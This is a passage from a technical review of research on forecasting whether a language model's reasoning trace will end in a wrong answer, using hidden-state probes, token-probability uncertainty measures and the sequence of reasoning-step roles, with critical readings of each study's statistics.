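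The token limit may also explain the probes' high scores. The 72-billion-parameter model solved fewer problems than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, which is implausible as a measure of ability. The experiments capped traces at 512 or 1,024 tokens, and a model that writes longer solutions would hit the cap more often. If those traces counted as wrong, a probe at the last token could score highly by detecting that the trace had stopped mid-solution. Ten training problems were enough for an AUROC of 0.917 on Qwen2.5-3B, so right and wrong traces must differ in some large and simple way at that token. Kirin found that a cap can greatly distort labels. On GSM8K, 60.6% of one model's answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens, while 94.2% of its readable answers did with a limit of 448.

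In a separate evaluation of Qwen2.5-3B on 89 traces, a probe that used only the first reasoning step had an AUROC of 0.787 (95% interval 0.634 to 0.840). Yuan and colleagues describe this as 98% of full-trace performance, which was 0.800 in this evaluation rather than 0.953. They don't explain why the last token of the finished trace was so much less informative in this sample. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the first-step probe had an AUROC of 0.686.

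Yuan and colleagues argue that the warning does not appear in the text. A classifier that used only word frequencies in the first step had an AUROC of 0.590, about 0.20 below the probe's. They also asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. Its ratings averaged 4.87 for right answers and 4.55 for wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.674. The ratings were therefore a poor warning, at least for this small model and this prompt.

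The comparison with text is less convincing, because word frequencies cannot show whether a calculation is correct. In one of the paper's own examples of a hidden error, the trace calculates a farm's weekly milk by multiplying the daily amount by 30, a mistake anyone reading it can see. Stronger text classifiers have come closer to matching probes of the hidden states. Kirin tested a probe on a model with 2.6 billion parameters answering artificial logic questions, using only the first 48 tokens of each response and excluding responses that had already stated an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, but a language model fine-tuned to read the same tokens did about as well.

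Subhnil and colleagues found a similarly small gap in a much larger test. Their probe used the hidden states of every step so far and reached an AUROC of 0.81 at the end of the trace for both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. A classifier given eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's advantage was larger than chance would explain, but smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful gain.

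That probe also missed many of the traces for which a warning would matter most. For the 8-billion-parameter model, even at the final step, it gave a success probability of at least 0.5 to 81% of the traces that had become unrecoverable partway through and to 47% of near misses, which were still recoverable at the end. Raising the cutoff would catch more of both but cause more false alarms.

### A weak signal for traces that never finish

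Oladri and colleagues also tried to predict which of their 200 AIME traces would run out of tokens. A reliable warning would be very useful because it could come thousands of tokens before the limit.

At token 50, the probe had an AUROC of 0.615, with a standard deviation of 0.066 across the five test groups. A classifier using token entropy, repeated phrases and the token count had an AUROC of 0.541. The probe did not improve with more text, and its AUROC stayed between 0.561 and 0.615 at nine checkpoints from token 50 to token 300. It beat the other classifier at eight of them, and its average advantage over all nine was 0.035. A test of the whole series gave p = 0.063, meaning that an advantage at least this large would arise about 6% of the time if the hidden states added nothing. The advantage was not statistically significant at any single checkpoint.

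The scoring also favoured both classifiers. Whenever an AUROC fell below 0.5, Oladri and colleagues replaced it with one minus its value, arguing that a linear probe might have its labels reversed. But training fixes which direction means failure, so a probe that ranks new traces backwards has failed. If the researchers did this separately in each test group of 40 traces, a useless probe would average an AUROC of about 0.58. The evidence for a signal at token 50 is therefore weak, and even an AUROC of 0.615 would be too low to justify aborting traces.

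### Signals that start strong and signals that build up

The timing of the signal matters as much as its strength. Yuan and colleagues measured the gap between the average risk scores of wrong and right traces at each step. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap was widest at the first step, at 0.41, while in Qwen2.5-7B it grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the trace.

Afzal and colleagues' olympiad results and David's both resemble the first pattern, since predictions improved little or not at all after the start. Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, found another strong early signal in three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They treated the successive hidden states as a path and measured features such as its average position and speed. These features predicted the outcome from the first 20% of the tokens with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.88, though on only 86 problems.

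Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of a signal that builds up during reasoning, in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve GSM8K problems in numbered steps and measured how far the last-layer hidden state moved from one step to the next. Between steps 1 and 2, it moved about the same distance on average in right traces (170.1 units) and wrong ones (169.8). Between the last step and the marker that introduces the answer, it moved 115.0 units in right traces and 101.6 in wrong ones. Logistic probes also distinguished right traces from wrong ones better at the end. Their AUROC, averaged over layers, was 0.63 using the first two steps and 0.83 using the end of the trace, with a peak of 0.87 at layer 29.

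Two studies of longer reasoning also found late differences. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) found that the hidden states of right and wrong traces from a reasoning model differed mainly near the end. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) found the clearest separation on AIME problems in the middle and later stages of reasoning.

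The two patterns probably arise because early readings mostly reflect the problem, while later ones increasingly reflect the work on it. David's mix of easy and hard problems gave an early probe large differences in difficulty to detect. GSM8K problems are more alike, so failures there may depend more on slips during the solution. The signal includes more than difficulty, though, since Kirin's probe scored the right answer above a wrong answer to the same question in 74% of 73 pairs.

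The type of model may matter too. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tried to predict a model's final answer from its hidden states before it began to reason. On all but one dataset, this worked much less well for GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, than for ordinary instruction-tuned models. The paper suggests that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the trace. A linear probe may also miss some of the information that is present early. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe on GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort had an AUROC of 0.64 before the model wrote anything, and a small neural network had 0.76. Neither explanation covers every case, since David found a strong early signal in a reasoning model and Yuan and colleagues found a slowly growing one in an ordinary model.

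If the signal is strongest at the start, one early reading may be enough, and the operator can act before the model generates the rest of the trace. But if that reading mostly reflects the problem, a second attempt by the same model may well get the same warning. If the signal builds up over the trace, the monitor needs repeated readings, and waiting for a more accurate one leaves less time to act. The builder also has to train and calibrate the probe at each checkpoint, because a risk score of 0.4 may mean something different at token 100 than at token 5,000. Builders of monitors for agents also have to choose when to take readings, and *Doomed from the Start* (2026) places its probes at several rounds of an agent's run.

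AUROC can also rise late in a trace because the answer has already appeared in the text. Kirin originally cut each trace just before its final-answer line. A later check found that the correct conclusion appeared before that cut in 56% of the readable responses to 510 logic questions. A builder who wants to measure forecasting has to exclude such traces or move the cut earlier.

Whatever pattern a probe shows may not carry over to other problems. The score of Sun and colleagues' best probe fell from 0.87 on GSM8K to 0.73 on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, and to 0.64 on multiple-choice questions from many subjects. It also fell to 0.60 on GSM8K when the model's solutions did not have to follow a set format. Yuan and colleagues' probes, trained on mathematics, scored only 0.54 and 0.55 on science questions.

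A probe's probabilities may become inaccurate on a new dataset even when its ranking holds up. Zhang and colleagues' probe for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on MATH, still had an AUROC of 0.76 on the harder AIME problems. But its probabilities were off by 0.28 on average, compared with 0.03 on MATH, so a threshold chosen on MATH could trigger warnings far too often or too rarely on AIME.

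## Warnings from the model's token probabilities

The simplest signals built from token probabilities need no training, unlike probes, and a monitor can compute them from only the 20 largest probabilities at each step. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues could therefore test GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *How Language Models Fail* (2026), but not Anthropic's Claude models, which returned no probabilities.

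A model often becomes less certain what to write when its reasoning is going wrong, and these signals are meant to detect that change. But it can also reach a wrong answer with little uncertainty anywhere in the trace.

### Entropy, confidence and shift

Let p₁, p₂, … be the probabilities of the possible next tokens, from the largest down. Token entropy is

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ,

with natural logarithms. It is zero when one token has all the probability and log n when n tokens are equally likely.

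Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use a different score, *token confidence*:

C = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ, summed over the k most likely tokens.

Despite the minus sign, a higher C means more certainty. When the most likely token has nearly all the probability, the other k − 1 tokens have tiny probabilities, whose negative logarithms are large.

Suppose that the model in the tank example has just written "240 − 90 =" and that only four tokens can come next.

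| Probabilities of the four tokens | Entropy H | Confidence C (k = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.41 | 2.76 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.28 | 1.51 |
| 0.50, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.71 | 3.80 |

In the first row, C is (0.11 + 2.81 + 3.51 + 4.61)/4 = 2.76. Both measures rate the first row as more certain than the second. In the third row, two tokens are almost equally likely. Entropy rates this row as less certain than the first, but C rates it as the most certain of the three, because C depends mainly on how improbable the remaining candidates are. A monitor that uses C could therefore miss a moment when the model is about to pick one of two numbers almost at random.

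A third quantity measures how far the model's predictions shift from one token to the next. If P and Q are two successive next-token distributions and M is their average, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is

D = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M).

D is zero when P and Q are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when they have no token in common. D is often large in ordinary writing. For example, after "240" the model may be nearly certain of a minus sign, and after the minus sign nearly certain of "90", so D is close to its maximum although nothing has gone wrong.

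### Sudden drops and when they come

Averaging any of these quantities over a whole trace can hide the passage that matters. In an invented example, a trace with an average confidence of 12 in each of four equal stretches has the same overall average as one with 14, 14, 6 and 14, even though confidence fell sharply in the second trace's third stretch. A running average also reacts more slowly as the trace grows, since 500 uncertain tokens hardly move an average over 10,000. Fu and colleagues therefore score a trace by its least confident stretch.

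*I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for a spike at a single token. It adds the shift (D) to the entropy (H) at each token and scores each trace by the highest sum. On 300 GSM8K problems, with traces of at most 128 tokens, the score predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.68 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.66 to 0.74 for Llama-3.2-1B, depending on how randomly the model sampled its tokens. Using only the first 50 tokens gave 0.605 and 0.665. The shift alone scored 0.52 on the Llama model, little better than guessing, so entropy probably accounts for most of the score's predictive power. These are very small models, and the Llama model solved only 9% to 12% of the problems.

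The timing of the spike made a large difference in a separate run of 100 traces from the same Llama model.

| Position of the highest spike | Traces | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the trace | 57 | 46% |
| Second quarter | 29 | 35% |
| Second half | 14 | 14% |

Chen, Cheng and colleagues call early instability "corrective" when the model then settles on a right answer, and late instability "destructive" when a wrong one follows. They argue that a model needs some remaining text to recover. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* similarly found that models recovered more often from a wrong commitment made early. But the 14% in the last row represents two right answers, and more than half of the traces with early spikes still failed. A live monitor can't compute a spike's position relative to the finished length, but Chen, Cheng and colleagues found the same ordering when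 they located the spike within a fixed early window.

### Stopping low-confidence traces

Fu and colleagues' method, DeepConf, stops a trace while the model is still writing it if the model's confidence drops. It is meant for operators who sample many traces of the same problem and choose the final answer by vote.

For each problem, DeepConf first generates 16 complete traces. It computes the average confidence over every stretch of 2,048 tokens and records each trace's lowest average. It uses these 16 lows to set a threshold for that problem, which 90% of the traces would have passed in the cautious version and only 10% in the aggressive version. DeepConf then tracks the same moving average in every new trace and aborts the trace as soon as the average falls below the threshold. It chooses the answer by a vote among the finished traces, weighted by confidence. Sampling ends when one answer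 has 95% of the weight or the number of traces reaches 512.

The table compares DeepConf with a plain majority vote over 512 traces on two sets of competition problems.

| Model and problems | Majority vote: accuracy | Cautious: tokens saved | Cautious: accuracy | Aggressive: tokens saved | Aggressive: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 40.9% | 81.4% | 69.0% | 86.4% |
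| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 23.5% | 70.0% | 64.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 80.1% | 33.7% | 80.2% | 52.9% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.4% | 18.8% | 63.6% | 43.8% | 64.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 56.0% | 97.0% | 84.7% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 32.0% | 93.0% | 76.2% | 92.0% |

Part of this saving comes from agreement between traces rather than from warnings. If the first 16 traces already agree, DeepConf stops there and skips the other 496 without aborting any. The saving is also measured against a baseline of 512 traces. Someone who would otherwise generate only one trace would save nothing, because DeepConf needs 16 complete traces just to set the threshold.

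One advantage of the threshold over the probes in the previous section is that a problem does not trigger alarms just by being hard, because the threshold comes from other attempts at the same problem. Any gain in accuracy must therefore come from differences between traces of one problem.

The aggressive version is still a poor template for a monitor that watches a single attempt, because it aborts most of the traces that would have succeeded. GPT-OSS-120B solves 91.8% of the AIME 2025 problems in one attempt. If only about a tenth of its traces finish, success recall can't be much above 11%. Voting can still work because it needs only a few good traces to survive.

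### Committed failure and persistent uncertainty

DeepConf checks for a drop in confidence anywhere in the trace. Thoria and colleagues argue that which part of the trace best predicts failure depends on how the model fails. In a *committed failure*, the model settles on a wrong approach early, and its uncertainty up to that point predicts failure better than its uncertainty over the whole trace. In *persistent uncertainty*, the model never settles on an approach, and the forecast keeps improving until the trace ends.

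The researchers tested this on eight models, from Qwen3.5-2B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with one trace per question. The questions covered grade-school and competition mathematics, graduate-level science, and programming. At each token, they computed the entropy of the model's token probabilities and four related measures, such as the gap between the two highest probabilities. They took the mean and maximum of each measure over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and over the whole trace. A logistic regression predicted failure from the ten numbers for a given length. Wrong traces tend to be longer, so the researchers removed everything after the final answer to reduce the effect of length.

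They scored the predictions by the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC). Precision is the share of alarms that are right, recall is the share of failures caught, and the curve plots one against the other as the alarm threshold changes. A perfect monitor scores 1, and random guessing scores the failure rate.

| Model and problems | 128 tokens | 256 | 400 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | Whole trace |
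|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, programming | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o, competition mathematics | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

For Gemma, the score peaks at 256 tokens and then falls. Thoria and colleagues call this peak the *commitment point*. GPT-4o has no commitment point because its score rises to the end.

Of 23 combinations of model and problem set, some of them split by difficulty, 14 showed committed failure and nine showed persistent uncertainty. No single model or subject accounts for either pattern. GPT-4o, for example, showed persistent uncertainty in mathematics and weak signs of commitment on science questions. Under the framework, the best early window should predict failure better than the whole trace in the committed cases but not in the persistent ones. This held in 20 of the 23 cases, including all 14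 committed ones. In the other three, all persistent, the early window was better by less than 0.003.

The count of 20 is weaker evidence than it looks. Thoria and colleagues classify a case as committed when an early window beats the whole trace and then test for the same thing, so the 14 successes follow from the definition. Only the nine persistent cases could have gone against the prediction, and guessing by coin toss would get at least six of nine right about a quarter of the time. The researchers also picked the best of up to six windows, so one will sometimes come out ahead by chance. The average advantage in the committed cases was 0.013, and in most of them the 95% interval included zero. Gemma's advantage on programming problems, 0.056 with an interval from 0.015 to 0.105, is one of the few clear ones.

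Even where the peak is real, later tokens may still carry information. The classifier uses only means and maxima, and a mean over 2,000 tokens dilutes whatever happened in the first 256. A monitor that kept its early measurements and added later ones might not get worse as it read more tokens. The pattern also describes a set of traces, and nobody can tell from a single trace whether its failure is committed. An operator would therefore need labelled traces from the same model and task to find the best window.

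Thoria and colleagues also excluded cases that fell outside a workable range, for instance because the model failed too often and the signal's AUROC was below 0.55. Every model they tried on law-school admission questions fell outside this range. Excluding such cases is reasonable for comparing the two patterns, but it means the 23 cases can't show how often token probabilities are useful at all.

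Thoria and colleagues compared agreement between attempts with uncertainty within a single trace on the science questions, using 15 attempts per question from one model with committed failures and two with persistent uncertainty. Agreement had a PR-AUC of about 0.78, and single-trace uncertainty about 0.42. Agreement was much the better signal even for the committed model. This is some evidence against the idea that such a model repeats the same wrong answer when it tries again, which would make agreement a misleading sign of success. Single-trace uncertainty was more useful for deciding when to skip the extra attempts. For the committed model, an operator could have skipped them on the 30% of questions with the most confident traces without missing any of the 20 questions on which the majority answer was wrong.

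In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) studied confidence across the whole trace and found the signal near the end. They trained a small neural network to predict success from the sequence of token-confidence values, without the question, the text or the hidden states. Using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, they sampled 128 traces per question for 1,200 questions from each of three benchmarks, and kept the test questions separate from the training questions. The network ranked traces better than the average confidence over the same final stretch, so the order of the values carries information that an average loses.

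Liu and colleagues gave the network either the first or the last part of a trace, with the same number of tokens in each, and the last part generally worked better. Stretches of 64 tokens were also more informative the closer they were to the end. These results don't directly contradict Thoria and colleagues, who compared early windows with the whole trace, not with its end. But they are discouraging for early warning, and the network may have partly learned how a model's confidence looks as it writes out a right or wrong answer.

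The practical gain was small. Compared with a plain majority vote, weighting votes by the network's scores raised accuracy from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 94.9% on competition mathematics and from 81.7% to 82.4% on science and mathematics exam questions. Each set had 300 test questions, so the largest gain was about two more correct answers.

### Uncertainty about the final answer

Token entropy reflects uncertainty about wording as well as uncertainty about the answer. A model may split its probability between starting a sentence with "So" and "Thus" even when both lead to the same answer. Some researchers therefore measure *answer entropy*. They sample several rollouts from a prefix and compute the entropy from the share of rollouts that reach each answer. This method doesn't require token probabilities.

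Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, took one trace from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 300 GSM8K problems and sampled five completions after every step to measure answer entropy. Zhao called a trace monotone if its entropy never rose by more than 0.01 from one step to the next. The model answered correctly in 152 of the 221 monotone traces (68.8%) and 37 of the other 79 (46.8%), an odds ratio of 2.5. The total fall in entropy did not predict whether the answer was right.

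A rise in answer entropy can be detected as soon as it happens, so it could serve as a live warning. On these 300 problems, it would have correctly flagged 42 of the 111 failures (38%) and wrongly flagged 37 of the 189 successes (20%). The warning is noisy because, with five samples, a single differing answer raises the entropy from 0 to 0.50. However, taking three or ten samples instead changed the gap between the two groups by less than 1.5 percentage points.

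Zhao also found that monotone traces were correct more often than other traces in further experiments. On all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, monotone traces were correct 93.2% of the time and the others 81.7%. The figures were 63.7% and 30.4% on MATH-500, and 72.3% and 37.6% for Mistral-7B on 300 GSM8K problems. Three repeats of the original experiment with different random seeds gave smaller gaps than the first run, between 5 and 14 points.

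Length explains some of this, since a trace with more steps has more chances to show a rise. Ranking the original traces from shortest to longest separated right from wrong about as well as monotonicity did. But monotonicity still had an odds ratio of about 2.4 after Zhao controlled for length and two signs of difficulty. The method also uses about 1,500 tokens per question, roughly three times the length of the longest trace it checked.

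### Confident mistakes

Signals based on uncertainty miss failures in which the model is certain. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) found in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* that models are often certain of wrong answers by the end of a trace. They took DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-8B traces on problems from American mathematics competitions, cut them at several points, added a sentence that made the model answer at once, and sampled eight answers from each cut. Answer entropy fell along the trace in much the same way at every level of difficulty and ended low whether the answer was right or wrong, so they left it out of their main analysis. This result agrees with Zhao's finding that the total fall in entropy predicts nothing. The cuts were a quarter of a trace apart, so they could easily have missed brief rises of the kind Zhao counted.

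Other methods have the same problem. Zhao found that 31% of monotone traces were wrong. Fu and colleagues name confidence in wrong reasoning as a key limitation of DeepConf. When they kept only the 10% of GPT-OSS-120B's finished HMMT traces with the most confident endings, voting accuracy fell from 92.9% to 88.9%. On ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, Chen, Cheng and colleagues found the relation reversed, with more unstable traces more often right. They attribute this to wrong answers that the model reaches without visible instability, though right answers were also very rare in that test. On the same questions, Liu and colleagues' network did only slightly better than chance with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but much better with a 7-billion-parameter one.

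Confident mistakes also undermine stopping rules that treat stable confidence as a sign that the model has finished. Training that rewards low entropy could make such mistakes more common.

Entropy also has the limitation that it measures how spread out the answers are without recording what they are. Suppose that 12 of 16 rollouts from an early prefix of the tank trace end in 230, the right answer, and four in 240. From a later prefix, four end in 230 and 12 in 240. The answer entropy is 0.56 both times, but the continuation value has fallen from 0.75 to 0.25.

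Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, avoid this loss by recording the share of rollouts that end in each answer at every checkpoint. They distinguish four kinds of failure by whether the right answer leads, meaning that no other answer is more common among the rollouts:

- The right answer never leads.
- It leads at the start and has lost the lead by the end.
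- It takes the lead partway through and loses it again.
- It still leads at the end, but the trace happens to finish with a different answer.

The first kind resembles the capability gap of Subhnil and colleagues, though here a fair share of the rollouts may still reach the right answer. In the second and third kinds, the model switches away from a right answer it favoured earlier, and an alarm when it switches could be worth acting on.

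Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues applied this to 16 open models with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters, on mathematics and science questions. When they compared different models' traces on the same question, traces with nearly the same entropy curve could still differ in which answer was leading and in how they succeeded or failed. Models with similar accuracy also had quite different mixtures of the four kinds of failure.

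A live monitor has no access to the right answer, so it can't identify which of these failures is under way. It can detect that the leading answer has changed, but the same change occurs when a model corrects itself. The method also requires 16 rollouts every 16 tokens, or more than 600 for a 600-token trace, which is far too many for live use. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues leave open whether approximations could use less compute and whether the extra detail would improve error prediction.

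## Warnings from the written reasoning

Checking each sentence of a trace for errors can miss a failure. Zhu and colleagues found that after an early wrong turn, the reasoning often stays locally coherent while heading for a wrong answer. Researchers have therefore looked for warnings in the order of a trace's steps, in contradictions between distant sentences, and in words that express doubt.

### Turning sentences into roles

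Sourav and Balwani reduce a trace to a sequence of roles. Their models work on Boolean satisfiability problems, where the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes every clause, such as "A or B", true. A solver program checks the answers. Text-matching rules give each sentence in the trace one of six roles: planning, assignment (giving a variable a value), verification (checking a clause), backtracking, finalisation or other.

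Here is an invented trace for the formula (A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C).

| | Sentence | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I will start with A, which appears in two clauses. | planning |
| 2 | Set A and B to true. | assignment |
| 3 | The first clause holds because A is true. | verification |
| 4 | The second clause needs C, so set C to true. | assignment |
| 5 | The second clause now holds. | verification |
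| 6 | The third clause fails because B and C are both true. | verification |
| 7 | Go back and make C false. | backtracking |
| 8 | The third clause now holds. | verification |
| 9 | The first clause still holds. | verification |
| 10 | The formula is satisfiable with A and B true and C false. | finalisation |

The answer is wrong, because making C false breaks the second clause and the model never rechecks it.

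Ten sentences make nine transitions from one role to the next. Let P_ij be the share of transitions out of role i that lead to role j. Five transitions start from verification: two lead to more verification, and one each to assignment, backtracking and finalisation. The shares are therefore 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Each of the other roles leads to only one next role. *Transition entropy* measures how varied these choices are:

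H = −Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ P_ij log P_ij,

where wᵢ is the share of all transitions that start from role i. The inner sum gives 1.33 for verification and zero for the other roles, so H = 5/9 × 1.33 = 0.74.

*Cycle rate* measures how often a trace returns to a recent pattern of roles. One way to compute it is as the fraction of transitions that already occurred among the previous five. Here, the transitions from assignment to verification and from verification to verification each recur once, which gives 2/9, or 0.22. Sourav and Balwani define both statistics only in words, so these formulas are one reasonable reading, and the values are not comparable with theirs.

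These statistics don't measure whether any sentence is true. If the model had made B false instead of C in sentence 7, the answer would have been right, but the ten roles could have stayed the same. Role statistics can therefore only reflect tendencies across many traces.

### What distinguishes failing traces

Sourav and Balwani chose the difficulty separately for each model, keeping levels at which the model solved 30% to 90% of the problems. These limits are a rule of thumb. Easier levels produce too few failures to study, and on harder levels the model usually fails, so a failing trace may not look unusual for it.

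They then compared wrong and right traces for the same problem and prompt. Each cell below gives the average for the wrong traces, then for the right ones.

| | Llama3-8B wrong, Qwen3-14B right | Llama3-8B wrong, Llama3-70B right | Llama3-8B wrong, Llama3-8B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 40.1 / 60.0 | 41.9 / 32.5 | 40.7 / 41.1 |
| Share of verification | 0.61 / 0.49 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 0.60 / 0.63 |
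| Cycle rate | 0.56 / 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.55 / 0.56 |
| Transition entropy | 0.58 / 0.85 | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.59 / 0.61 |
| Share of backtracking | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.04 / 0.01 | 0.04 / 0.02 |

In the first comparison, the failing model checks clauses more and repeats itself more than the successful model. It also starts its final answer earlier, 77% of the way through the trace instead of 90%. Both models mention about the same number of the formula's clauses. Sourav and Balwani call this apparent pattern *premature verification collapse*.

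But a monitor usually watches one model, so the last column matters most, and the pattern almost disappears there. In the three models tested this way, wrong traces had a slightly lower cycle rate than right ones, the opposite of the first comparison. Transition entropy was lower in wrong traces from Llama3-8B but higher in those from Llama3-70B and OLMo2-13B. The clearest consistent difference was more backtracking in wrong traces, but it was small. Llama3-8B averaged about 1.6 backtracking sentences per wrong trace and 0.8 per right one, a difference too small to judge a single trace by.

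### Flag rates without false-alarm rates

Sourav and Balwani turned these statistics into a warning by recomputing them on longer and longer prefixes of each trace. They expressed each statistic relative to its average for that model and difficulty level, and flagged a trace when its combined score crossed a threshold. They set the thresholds using correct traces from half of the problems and tested them on the other half.

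| Model | Wrong traces flagged before the answer | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 80.2% | 23 sentences |
| OLMo2-13B | 78.2% | 17.5 sentences |
| Llama3-70B | 35.7% | 0 sentences |

The paper and its appendix don't give the matching false-alarm rates, though the discussion acknowledges that a practical evaluation would need them. The flag rates alone are little evidence of the monitor's value, since flagging every trace at its first sentence would catch 100% of failures with an even longer lead. If half of Llama3-8B's traces fail, 89% of the alarms would be right at a false-alarm rate of 10%, but only 53% at a rate of 70%. At the higher rate, aborting every flagged trace would also stop most of the traces that would have succeeded.

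The timing of the alarms suggests that the false-alarm rate may be high. Llama3-8B's wrong traces average about 40 sentences and start the final answer around sentence 31, so a typical alarm, 23 sentences before that, comes near sentence 8. But the score's AUROC rose above chance only near the end of the trace. If the score barely separated right traces from wrong ones at sentence 8, it was probably flagging many right ones too.

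When no assignment could satisfy a formula, the Llama and OLMo models often kept testing assignments instead of looking for a contradiction, and then wrongly declared the formula satisfiable. With answer-related features removed, role statistics from the whole trace identified these failures with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.91. The AUROCs fell to between 0.51 and 0.57 when the statistics came only from sentences before the answer, so the pattern is almost useless as an early warning, although it helped the researchers write a corrective prompt.

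A larger study gives better evidence that the order of roles contains an early signal. In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) grouped common sentence openings from 12 reasoning models into seven roles, without using outcome labels. For example, "wait" marks backtracking and "alternatively perhaps" marks hypothesising. They trained a small neural network to rank attempts at the same problem using only the sequence of roles.

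| Share of the trace read | AUROC, six benchmarks | AUROC, AIME |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.605 | 0.645 |
| 50% | 0.664 | 0.740 |
| 100% | 0.701 | 0.801 |

Ranking attempts at the same problem controls for difficulty but not for differences between models, because each problem's attempts came from all 12 models. A classifier that used both the roles and the sentence openings identified which model wrote a trace 80% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. The network may therefore have ranked some attempts by recognising the stronger models. Testing it on repeated attempts by a single model would show how much of the signal remains.

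Lee and colleagues also asked each model to read its own finished reasoning and predict whether the answer was right. Their predictions had an AUROC of 0.512, close to chance, so the role sequence contained information that the models did not use when judging their own work.

### Contradictions and words of doubt

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani et al., 2026) tested eight models on tasks that require finding the best explanation for some evidence, such as a diagnosis or the culprit in a mystery. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, split each reasoning trace into steps and marked features such as unresolved contradictions. These contradictions were more common from the first steps in traces that led to wrong answers, and the paper describes them as the earliest sign in the trace of an eventual error.

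The measure can't give a warning that early. A step counts as an unresolved contradiction if a later step contradicts it and the model never acknowledges the conflict. Suppose the model notes in step 1 of the tank problem that the tap runs for 10 minutes, but in step 6 multiplies the tap's flow by 6 minutes. The judge would mark step 1, but a monitor couldn't detect the contradiction until step 6. Even then, the model might notice the conflict and resolve it.

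Salimi and colleagues found that, around the middle of the trace, wrong attempts contained more hedging, backtracking and new hypotheses than right ones. A monitor could count these as they appear. The extra backtracking is consistent with Sourav and Balwani's comparisons within single models. However, Salimi and colleagues compared traces within each dataset, not within each problem, so harder problems could account for part of the difference. They also did not systematically evaluate the judge's accuracy.

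Some individual words also predict failure. *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) found that words such as "guess", "stuck" and "hard" in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were associated with wrong answers. This was true on two sets of questions: Omni-MATH, a set of mathematics problems of which both models solved about 70%, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects of which both solved about 9%.

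One rule predicts failure if any of the five most harmful words appears in the trace. It was scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

| Signal | Humanity's Last Exam | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Any of five words | 0.215 | 0.305 |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.085 | 0.065 |

The word rule is weak but better than the models' own confidence ratings. Longer traces are more likely to contain one of the words, which may explain some of the result on Omni-MATH, where accuracy fell as traces grew longer. Trace length is a less likely explanation on Humanity's Last Exam, where it had no clear relation to accuracy. The words may also just indicate that a question is hard, as Vanhoyweghen and colleagues acknowledge. The median trace had hedging words in about 20% of its sentences on Humanity's Last Exam and about 10% on Omni-MATH.

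A live monitor could apply the rule as soon as one of the words appears. But Vanhoyweghen and colleagues scored whole traces and did not report where the words occurred, so how early the warning would come is unknown.

### Predicting without trusting the text

None of these methods requires the written reasoning to report the model's computation accurately. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that a trace can help a model reach the right answer without being a valid derivation of it. Similarly, a sentence labelled "verification" may appear when the model has not checked anything. A forecast needs only a stable association between patterns in the text and outcomes, which researchers can test for on new problems.

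The labels seem to correspond to something inside the model. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes on the hidden states of three models identified every type of reasoning step tested better than the step's position in the trace did.

The drawback of relying on an association is that the same pattern can mean different things. Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, trained a small classifier to label steps as the model writes them. They tracked the ratio

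R = constructive steps / (constructive steps + evaluative steps),

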